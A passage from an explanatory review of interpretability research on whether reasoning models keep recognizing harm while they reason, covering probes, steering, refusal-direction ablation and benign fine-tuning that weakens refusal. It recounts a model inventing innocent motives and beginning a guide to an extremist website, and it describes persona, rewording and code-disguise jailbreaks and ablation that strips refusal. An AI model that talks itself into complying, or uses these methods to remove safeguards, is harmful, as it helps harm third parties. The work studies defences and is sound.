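# Whether a reasoning model keeps recognizing harm as it thinks

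## The question, and how hidden states are read

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are examples with openly available weights. The trace improves results in mathematics and programming, but some reasoning models help with harmful requests that the chat models they were built from would have refused, often after writing in the trace that the request is harmful. Many researchers had expected the trace to improve safety too, because a model that can think about a request before answering should notice more often that it ought to refuse.

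Yong and Bach (2025) print one such trace in full in *Self-Jailbreaking*. A user asks for help setting up a website for an extremist movement. The model is s1.1-7B, an ordinary chat model that its developers trained further on about a thousand worked problems, mostly in science and math. In the sixth of the trace's 26 sentences, the model writes that promoting hate is illegal in many places. In the seventh, it proposes a mock site for educational purposes. Later it supposes that the user is curious, needs material for a story, or is a student researching extremism, though the user mentioned none of this. Near the end, it plans to warn about prison sentences and then outline the technical steps. The final answer follows that plan, calling such a site illegal and unethical and then starting a step-by-step guide in the next sentence.

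Yong and Bach tested models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful prompts, and measured the share of requests each model helped with. They call this share the harmful compliance rate, though papers often call it the attack success rate. The reasoning models had rates of 60 to 95 percent, compared with under 5 percent for their predecessors.

### Four explanations and their repairs

At least four different things could have gone wrong inside the model.

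The model may never have recognized the harm. Its sentence about illegality could be a stock phrase triggered by the wording of the request, with no internal distinction between this request and a harmless one. The fix would then be to teach the model that distinction or, if it can already make it but doesn't do so unprompted, to make it judge requests before helping. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning models can make the distinction but don't do so unprompted. When asked directly whether a request was harmful, the reasoning models it tested did about as well as ordinary chat models, yet they complied with most harmful requests. Instructing one 8-billion-parameter model to judge each request before responding reduced its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 83 to 51 percent. The paper's training method likewise adds a short harm assessment to the model's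 reasoning.

Alternatively, the model may recognize the harm at first but lose that signal as it reasons. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a lengthening trace draws the model's attention away from the request, so the request has less influence by the time the answer starts. Fixing this requires restoring attention to the request rather than teaching the model more about harm, and Wu and colleagues do so by re-emphasizing the input during reasoning. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead insert short safety reminders into the trace, timing them by the model's uncertainty about its next word. They report safety gains of up to 45.5 percentage points.

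On another account, the model first judged the request harmful, then supplied an innocent motive and ended up treating the request as acceptable. Repeating the request would not obviously help. In the extremist-website trace, the thirteenth sentence quotes the request word for word, and three sentences later the model is guessing at motives again. The steps where the model revises its judgment need correcting. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, keep the part of a trace that identifies the risk, rewrite the analysis that follows it, and train the model on the result. This reduced Qwen3-32B's harmful compliance on one set of adversarial prompts from 35 to 3 percent.

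Finally, the model may still have represented the request as harmful while it wrote the guide, but failed to refuse. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, train the link between recognizing harm and refusing. They fine-tune a model so that its internal signals of harmfulness and refusal rise together, and report that harmful compliance under attack fell by a factor of more than four in two chat models.

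A successful fix does not prove that the diagnosis behind it was right. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 extra examples of safety reasoning, harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 80 to 5 percent, but about 37 percent of the safe responses still had the same kind of excuses in their traces. Any training that simply pushes a model towards refusal will also lower harmful compliance, but it risks raising the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests a model refuses.

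Reading the traces narrows the possibilities somewhat. Mao and colleagues ran 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and had another language model check whether each trace identified the risk. In nearly 80 percent of the unsafe cases, it did. Of these, 57 to 59 percent, depending on the model, attached a warning and answered anyway, which looks as if the model still judged the request harmful. Another 37 to 41 percent recast the user's purpose as benign, which looks as if the model revised that judgment. But the extremist-website trace does both, and a written trace may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

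Asking the model raises a different problem, because its answer can depend on when it is asked. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents, models that operate software screen by screen. When agents with reasoning switched on were shown all of a task's pages together and asked, they said to stop in 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks. Acting on the same pages, they carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harms, most of which they had said to stop. But when asked during the task, several screens after the decisive fact had appeared, agents said to stop in only 2 to 14 percent of harmful tasks. Perhaps they mostly lacked the judgment that they should stop while acting, rather than having it and acting against it.

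So it makes sense to look at the model's hidden states while it works. In a recognition failure, the model complies and its hidden states do not mark the request as harmful. In an action failure, the model complies even though its hidden states still mark the request as harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* that a refusal rate does not distinguish the two. The classification also depends on where the hidden states are read. If the model complies and the signal is strong at the end of the request but gone by the end of the trace, reading at the end of the request gives an action failure, while reading at the end of the trace gives a recognition failure.

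### From the request to the answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it, and the list passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. A layer makes two additions to the list. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens; the other comes from a small network, the MLP, that works on each token separately. If xᵢ is the list for token i when it enters a layer, then, leaving out some normalization,

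yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

The running total is called the residual stream, and this view of the models goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so an early layer's contribution can still be readable in much later layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it and starts again.

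Each layer has many attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading from the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens, weighting what it reads, and writing the result into the current token's stream. Because a head never reads from later tokens, the hidden states at the end of the request stay the same however long the model goes on to reason. A harmfulness signal can fade only at later tokens, because heads there retrieve less of it or because other material outweighs it.

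The end of the request, the last token the user wrote, is the first point at which the model has access to the whole request. The chat template then adds a few fixed formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. The model computes the first token of its own text at the last of these, the end of the template. An ordinary chat model begins its answer there, so by that point it must have settled on something like an apology or "Sure". A reasoning model first writes its trace, between an opening and a closing marker, and then its final answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) observe in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the decision to refuse could therefore occur before the trace, anywhere inside it, or in the transition from trace to answer.

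### Reading a hidden state

The usual instrument is a linear probe. It takes a hidden state h, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a probe works. Let w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. For the hidden state (2, 1), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.82. If the hidden state some sentences later is (1, 2), the sum is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the probability is 0.38. If this is a probe for harmfulness, its reading has changed from "probably harmful" to "probably not harmful".

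Researchers obtain w and b from labelled examples, and the labels determine what the probe is meant to detect. Training on harmful and harmless requests produces a harmfulness probe, while training on refusals and ordinary answers produces a refusal probe. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, needed only 256 examples to train a refusal probe with over 95 percent accuracy on held-out cases. Researchers fit a frozen probe on one model and apply it unchanged to a later version. This tests whether the information is still in the same place in the hidden states, whereas fitting a new probe on the later version would show only that the information is still there in some form.

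Three measures describe how well a probe's scores separate harmful from harmless requests. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Balanced accuracy needs a threshold: it averages the share of harmful requests above the threshold and the share of harmless requests below it. The separation d′ is a distance,

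d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

where the pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within the two groups.

AUROC, balanced accuracy and d′ can disagree sharply. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, three harmless ones score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5, then AUROC and balanced accuracy are both 1 and d′ is 6. If the harmful scores then fall to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 while the harmless ones stay the same, AUROC is still 1 because every harmful request still outranks every harmless one. Balanced accuracy drops to 0.5 because the probe now misses all the harmful requests, and d′ falls to about 2.5. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) notes that AUROC depends on the order of the scores, while accuracy at a fixed threshold also depends on their values. A claim that a model "still recognizes" harm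 can therefore be true by one measure and false by another.

A probe can read a property that the model may not use. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe for whether a request was longer than the median of its class. At the end of the template, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, although these models presumably don't refuse requests for being long.

### Changing a hidden state

Researchers test whether a signal affects a model's behavior by altering the signal and observing what the model does. They start from a direction in the space of hidden states, commonly found by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, a method called difference of means.

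r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

If the averages are (2, 1) and (0.5, 1.5), then r = (1.5, −0.5). We chose these numbers so that r matches the weights of the probe above. With real data the two usually differ somewhat, because fitting a probe also takes account of how the states scatter around their averages. Projection measures how far a state extends along r. It is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the state and r, divided by the length of r, which is about 1.58 here. The state (2, 1) projects to 1.58 and the later state (1, 2) to 0.32.

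Steering adds r, or a multiple of it, to hidden states during generation. Added once to (1, 2) it gives (2.5, 1.5), and the probe's reading rises from 0.38 to 0.88. Ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along r:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂·h), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1

This turns (2, 1) into (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 2) into (0.7, 2.1). The probe gives both 0.27, so they no longer differ along this direction. Researchers can also ablate a component, for instance by multiplying one attention head's output by zero. In an actual experiment, the result that matters is whether the model starts or stops refusing, not the probe's reading.

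The best-known use of these tools predates most work on reasoning models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, none of which reasoned before answering. For each model, they subtracted the mean hidden state for 128 harmless instructions from the mean for 128 harmful ones, at every layer and every template token after the instruction, and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction from the hidden states at all layers and tokens made the models comply with harmful instructions they had almost always refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions; for example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

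Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ geometrically, although steering along any of them has much the same effect. In the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, ablation still raised harmful compliance, but less reliably, and it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 percent. Arditi and colleagues wrote that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction might equally represent harm or danger. That left open whether a model has one signal for both harm and refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* has since identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the one for refusal.

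## Harmfulness and refusal as separate internal signals

Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so researchers can tell the harmfulness and refusal signals apart only with requests that a model gets wrong, either harmful ones it accepts or harmless ones it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) relied on such cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

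The study started from the observation that deleting the chat template tokens after a request made chat models refuse noticeably fewer harmful requests. These tokens add no information about the request, so refusal must form at least partly at those tokens.

### Reading the two tokens

Zhao and colleagues sorted plain requests, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The refused harmful requests and the accepted harmless ones served as reference clusters. The test was which cluster the model's mistakes fell nearer to. One measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

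cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If c₁ is the average hidden state for refused harmful requests and c₂ the average for accepted harmless ones, then a hidden state h gets the score

s(h) = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂)

With the averages used earlier, c₁ = (2, 1) and c₂ = (0.5, 1.5), the state (1.5, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with c₁ and 0.79 with c₂. Its score is the difference, 0.20, which places it with the harmful requests.

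At the end of the request, the hidden states were grouped by harmfulness, whether the model went on to accept or refuse. Harmful requests that it accepted lay nearer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay nearer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, the states were instead grouped by whether the model accepted or refused, so accepted harmful requests lay with the other accepted requests. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighboring positions, but the end of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake were grouped by harmfulness in every model.

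The paper raises another possible explanation for the flip. By the end of the template, the model may no longer represent some harmful requests as harmful. Those requests would then cluster with harmless ones, and the clusters would still reflect harmfulness as the model represents it. Clustering alone can't rule this out, so the paper also uses steering.

### Steering the model's judgment

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by difference of means at the end of the request and took the refusal direction from the end of the template. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them, so refusals alone don't show that the directions do different things.

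Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the model has to use an agreeable word to report harm. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their conference slides give two examples. For a request about making a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model replied "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

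That last result suggests that the refusal direction probably promotes the word "No" itself, since a greater tendency to refuse should not make a model call a bomb harmless. In that case, the unchanged "No" about the cake doesn't prove that the model's judgment stayed the same, because a push towards "No" would produce that answer anyway. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger evidence, since steering moved the model away from a word associated with refusing. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words that mean refusal. They added that without the instruction to choose between the two words, a steered model may ignore the question and decline to answer.

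The steering result has only partly held up in newer models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added the harmfulness direction in Qwen2.5-14B and flipped 33 percent of its replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 23 percent at first but fell to zero in a stricter test that gave every direction the same length and used random directions as a control.

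### A detector that needs no second model

If the harmfulness signal persists when a model fails to refuse, it can be used to detect harmful requests that the model accepts. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which cluster its hidden state falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text, on attacks that the chat models had failed to refuse. Latent Guard correctly classified 75 percent of the requests to Qwen2 that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard was also good at identifying harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused, and it kept working after models were fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

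Since Qwen2 had complied with those persuasion requests, the 75 percent can be read as roughly dividing its failures, judged at the end of the request, into about three quarters action failures and one quarter recognition failures. This split depends on the detector's accuracy. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that linear directions can pick up superficial features of wording or structure instead of meaning, and that a high AUROC on familiar data can hide this. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does, so a single harmfulness direction will work better for some kinds of harm than others.

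### Recognition with the refusal heads switched off

If recognition and refusal are separate, it should be possible to raise one without the other. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Knowing without Acting* with three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used an existing algorithm to find the attention heads most responsible for refusal and ablated them. They assumed that harmful and harmless requests would then still differ in meaning but no longer in whether they trigger refusal, so a linear probe fitted after the ablation would give a direction for recognition alone.

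Finding the refusal direction took two subtractions, because switching heads off also has side effects unrelated to refusal. Harmless requests reveal those side effects, so subtracting the change seen on harmless requests from the change seen on harmful ones leaves roughly the refusal signal:

refusal ≈ (harmful, heads on − harmful, heads off) − (harmless, heads on − harmless, heads off)

In practice, they fitted a linear probe to tell the two kinds of change apart and used its weights as the direction.

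Wu and colleagues turned off the refusal heads, gave the models harmful requests, and added the recognition direction at strengths from 1 to 20. The answers became more explicit and more toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0 percent at every strength. So recognition seems to produce refusal only through these heads. The experiment can't show how often recognition fails to produce refusal in an intact model, because the researchers had turned off the heads that connect the two.

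In another experiment, they left the heads on. They wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, such as how to silence someone, and added the recognition direction to see whether the models would interpret the prompts as harmful and, if so, refuse. Separately, they added the refusal direction to harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

| Model | Prompts taken as harmful, before and after adding recognition | Of those after, share refused | Harmless Alpaca requests refused after adding refusal |
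|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% → 42% | 9.5% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% → 74% | 93.2% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% → 96% | 93.8% | 18% |

In Mistral and Qwen, recognizing harm led to refusal almost every time. Llama usually wrote the harmful version and attached a warning, much like the reasoning models that warn and then answer anyway. Some of this difference may come from the prompts. Half of them were requests for narrative, and a model shouldn't necessarily refuse to write a grim story.

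Subtracting the recognition direction from harmful requests gives a similar ranking of the models. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, this raised compliance from 2 to 24 percent in Llama, from 44 to 98 percent in Mistral and from 18 to 94 percent in Qwen. Qwen reached only 44 percent on a second set of harmful instructions. The two signals are separable in all three models, but unmodified Mistral and Qwen seem to refuse largely because they recognize harm, while Llama's refusal depends less on this one direction.

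### The same signals during the answer

Both studies measure the signals before the model has written anything, whereas Chua and colleagues also tracked them during the answer. They first computed the two prompt directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for each direction, so that the directions differ only in the token they come from. They then averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals, ordinary answers to harmless requests, and harmful answers, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction.

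harmfulness direction in the answer = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

refusal direction in the answer = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

Successful attacks on Llama had different effects on the harmfulness and refusal signals measured in the prompt. Asking the model to play a persona left the harmfulness signal high but suppressed refusal. Rewording the request suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. Once the model began answering, the harmfulness signal was strong for persona and reworded requests and moderate for code. The same reworded request can therefore count as a failure to recognize harm if measured at the end of the request, but as a failure to act on that recognition if measured a few words into the answer.

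The evidence for this is correlational. Chua and colleagues plotted each attack at the answer token where its signal peaked, so the plot shows that the signal appears early in the answer but not that it lasts. By then the model is also processing its own harmful words, so the signal may reflect those words rather than a fresh judgment of the request. The refusal signal also rose during persona and reworded attacks, even though the model was complying. Chua and colleagues think it rose too late to change the model's response, but another possible explanation is that this direction measures refusal poorly once an answer has begun.

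They found the directions in five model families. At the prompt, harmfulness and refusal were most distinct in Llama and Gemma and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. In the answer, at layer 27, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so Qwen's were closer to a single shared signal than to two independent ones.

Chua and colleagues' training method, HARC, links the two signals through a penalty. For a harmful prompt, part of that penalty is

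L = max(0, 0.5 − p₁) + max(0, 0.5 − p₂)

Here p₁ is the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p₂ is the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the template and the refusal direction. If p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training pushes the refusal signal up. Harmless prompts add a penalty whenever either cosine is above zero, and similar terms cover the answer. The formula only rewards the model for having both signals high on the same prompts, and doesn't make recognizing harm cause refusal.

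The fairest comparison for HARC is ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Averaged over four kinds of attack, harmful compliance in Llama fell from 43 percent to 16 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 9 percent with HARC. In Qwen, it fell from 63 percent to 26 and 13 percent, respectively. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 11 to 24 percent, while HARC lowered it to 3.5 percent. Coupling the signals may not explain all of HARC's advantage, because HARC also penalizes the model for drifting from its original answers to harmless prompts, and the ordinary fine-tuning had no such penalty.

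HARC was least effective against requests disguised as code, where harmful compliance fell only from 35 to 29 percent in Llama and from 42 to 34 percent in Qwen. HARC strengthens the link between recognizing harm and refusing, so it can't help much if the model hasn't recognized the harm. Chua and colleagues attribute the small drops to the lack of any harmfulness signal at the prompt for training to amplify.

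### What the refusal decision depends on

A model can represent whether an action is fair, honest or cruel, as well as whether a request is harmful. In principle, any of this information could influence refusal. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of it does, mainly in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a chat model whose developer, Ai2, has released checkpoints from throughout its training.

The test uses patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of closely matched requests on which the model's moral judgment differs. In one illustrative pair, the first request is for help embezzling an employer's funds and the second is for help managing them honestly. The patch replaces part of the hidden state from one request with part of the hidden state from the other just before the answer, where the model settles on refusing or complying.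 The test measures how far the patch moves the refusal signal and a second signal that tracks whether the model is about to approve or disapprove.

To find out which content matters, Reblitz-Richardson restricted the patch. Texts about moral and neutral situations supplied a set of directions that capture moral content, ranked by how much of the difference between the texts each one accounts for. Copying only the first k directions gives

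R(k) = signal change when patching k directions / signal change when patching everything

Patching k = 1, 3, 8 and 16 directions gave R values of 0.05, 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66 for moral judgment, and 0.03, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.24 for refusal. Patching the harmfulness direction alone gave 0.33 for refusal, and random directions gave values near zero. Beyond three directions, extra moral content kept changing the model's judgment but had no further effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and is largely unaffected by the rest of the model's moral knowledge.

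This causal result is limited. Even the harmfulness direction reproduces only a third of the full effect on refusal, so most of the difference between the two requests that affects the refusal decision remains unidentified. One estimate of the gap between judgment and refusal is 0.21, but its 95 percent interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson calculates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle whether the gap exists. The test also measures the internal refusal signal rather than actual refusals. OLMo-3 provides little data on actual refusals, since it refused only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests in a graded set.

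The other models gave different answers:

| Model | Refusal, moral directions patched | Refusal, harmfulness direction patched | Judgment, moral directions patched | What refusal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 | Mainly harm |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 | Broader moral content |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | about 0.66 | Unresolved |

Qwen's refusal responds to more than the harmfulness direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it draws on moral content as broadly as judgment does. The Llama figures come from layer 12 because Llama's refusal has settled by layer 16, where Reblitz-Richardson measured OLMo-3. At layer 12, OLMo-3 scores 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, so the contrast between the two models is smaller at the same layer than in the table. Patching is an intervention in all three models, but Reblitz-Richardson treats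 only the OLMo-3 result as a causal test and the others as a check on how far that result generalizes.

Ablation supports the finding for Llama. Removing its refusal direction cut its accuracy on a set of moral questions from 75 to 60 percent, while removing random directions of the same size had almost no effect. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, removing the refusal direction changed accuracy no more than removing random directions did.

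This may be compatible with *Knowing without Acting*, even though recognition rarely made Llama refuse in that study. If Llama's refusal depends on many kinds of moral content, pushing one recognition direction would change only some of them. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies computed their directions differently.

The training history of OLMo-3 also suggests that harmfulness and refusal have different origins. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the finished chat model with the direction computed from the same kinds of request before chat training. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.155, so most of the refusal signal seems to have come from chat training. However, *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining already steer the finished chat model, though less effectively than those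 from after chat training.

### Evidence from a reasoning model

None of the models discussed so far in this section writes a reasoning trace. GPT-OSS-20B does, and Reblitz-Richardson found a strong harmfulness signal in it at the end of the request, with a d′ of 5.01. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC above 0.999. The cosine between this harmfulness direction and the downstream refusal direction was 0.16, similar to the value in Llama 2.

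The measured overlap between harmfulness and refusal depends on where the refusal direction is computed. A refusal direction computed at the end of the request has a cosine of 0.977 with the harmfulness direction, but this is weak evidence that the signals overlap, because largely the same examples define both directions there. The cosine is 0.49 when the refusal direction is computed inside the reasoning trace, so the refusal signal during reasoning overlaps with harmfulness considerably more than the 0.16 would suggest.

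These figures are correlational, and attempts to intervene on refusal in GPT-OSS-20B have mostly failed. Ablating the direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4 percent of refusals on new requests, and ablating the one from the last token of the trace reversed none. Ablating a direction averaged over the whole trace removed 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson has not run the patching test on this model, although inserting arguments into its trace can stop it from refusing. It is therefore still unknown whether GPT-OSS-20B's harmfulness signal affects its refusals.

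## Whether recognition survives training that weakens refusal

Developers usually build a reasoning model by training an existing model further, and further training can weaken refusal even when the data contain nothing harmful. In an example from Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank, but after 200 training steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it answers with a numbered plan. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it still refuses. After the Alpaca training, the model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often.

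### Freezing the probe

To find out which, Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe for harmfulness at each layer of each original chat model, then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They didn't refit the probes because a refitted one could succeed even if the signal had moved.

Cao and colleagues tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made 120 of these with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training seven models on five harmless datasets with three random seeds gave 105 versions, and an eighth model gave 15 more. They made the other 18 by training all the weights of two of the models on three of the datasets.

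Refusal counted as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in every model, while training on GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B. The most compliant version, a Ministral-8B trained on programming instructions, complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests, up from 24.3 percent.

The probes read the end of the request and the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues had found the harmfulness and refusal signals respectively. Because AUROC was close to 1 at both positions, Cao and colleagues also measured how much of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests remained:

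retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model

Suppose that in the original model, a probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests are 8 apart and the typical spread within each group is 1, so d′ is 8. In the versions with weakened refusal, the gap between the averages at the end of the template shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. The gap in this example therefore becomes 4.24, d′ becomes 4.24 / 1.30 = 3.26, and retention is 3.26 / 8 = 0.41. The starting value of 8 is hypothetical and doesn't affect retention. Cao and colleagues report a median retention of 0.38, which is slightly different because a ratio of medians is not the same as the median of the ratios.

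The same numbers show how the distance can shrink while the ranking hardly changes. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a conversion that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, sets out. A d′ of 8 gives an AUROC of practically 1, and a d′ of 3.26 still gives 0.989.

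### Intact at the request, weaker before the answer

At the end of the request, the frozen probe separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions. AUROC was never below 0.9987 and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13, even in the versions that complied with most harmful requests. In the versions with weakened refusal, the hidden states had moved by a median of about half the distance between the average harmful and average harmless state, but this left the separation along the probe's direction intact.

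At the end of the template, median retention was 0.38 where refusal had weakened and 0.87 where it had held. Versions whose harmful compliance had risen more retained less separation, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all versions. Scores for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while scores for harmless requests had stayed where they were. The probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. But at the original threshold, it missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3 percent at the end of the request.

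The drift was largest for the requests that a model went on to help with. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is at 0 and its average harmful request is at 1, these requests had a median position of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those the model still refused. At the end of the request, the ones the model helped with were still at 0.95. The original model's scores barely predicted which requests would later succeed, so these were not mostly borderline cases to begin with.

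Individual requests don't always follow this pattern. In the Alpaca version of Llama, the reading at the end of the template fell from 0.65 to 0.01 for a request for tools that scrape email addresses, and the model complied. The reading fell from 0.97 to 0.30 for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but the model still declined. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B retained only 0.42 to 0.50 although their compliance rose by at most 8 points, while versions of Qwen3-32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 after rises of 11 to 20 points. So a low reading at the end of the template can't by itself explain a given level of compliance.

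Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position, but the timing is at least suggestive. Among the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the end of the template was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tried to establish a cause. They trained safety-trained models on as few as 100 harmless examples, which raised harmful compliance from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent. They then used the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were the final one and converts it into scores for possible next words. After the training, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. This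 is consistent with the refusal signal surviving the training but being outweighed by something else.

Guo and colleagues also copied hidden states between the model before and after training, at the point where it generates its first word, and found that the final layer mattered most for whether the model refused or complied. This result is less informative than it sounds because the measure of refusal comes from the final layer's state at that same point, so replacing that whole state changes the measure almost by construction. They also report that a fixed refusal-style prefix, with no further training, could cut harmful compliance by 50 percent, and infer that the model's knowledge of harm was intact. But a refusal-style prefix might make a model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not.

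### Whether the probe reads harm or wording

A probe that detected alarming vocabulary would also keep working after fine-tuning, because the words in the request stay the same. This is a serious concern for a result based on near-perfect AUROC, since *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports an AUROC of about 0.9 for harmfulness in a model close to random initialization, before it could have learned much about harm. Cao and colleagues also took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, which probably differ in style.

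Cao and colleagues ran several checks. The table gives median retention for each.

| Check | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal held | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe (main result) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe refitted on each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
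| Safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

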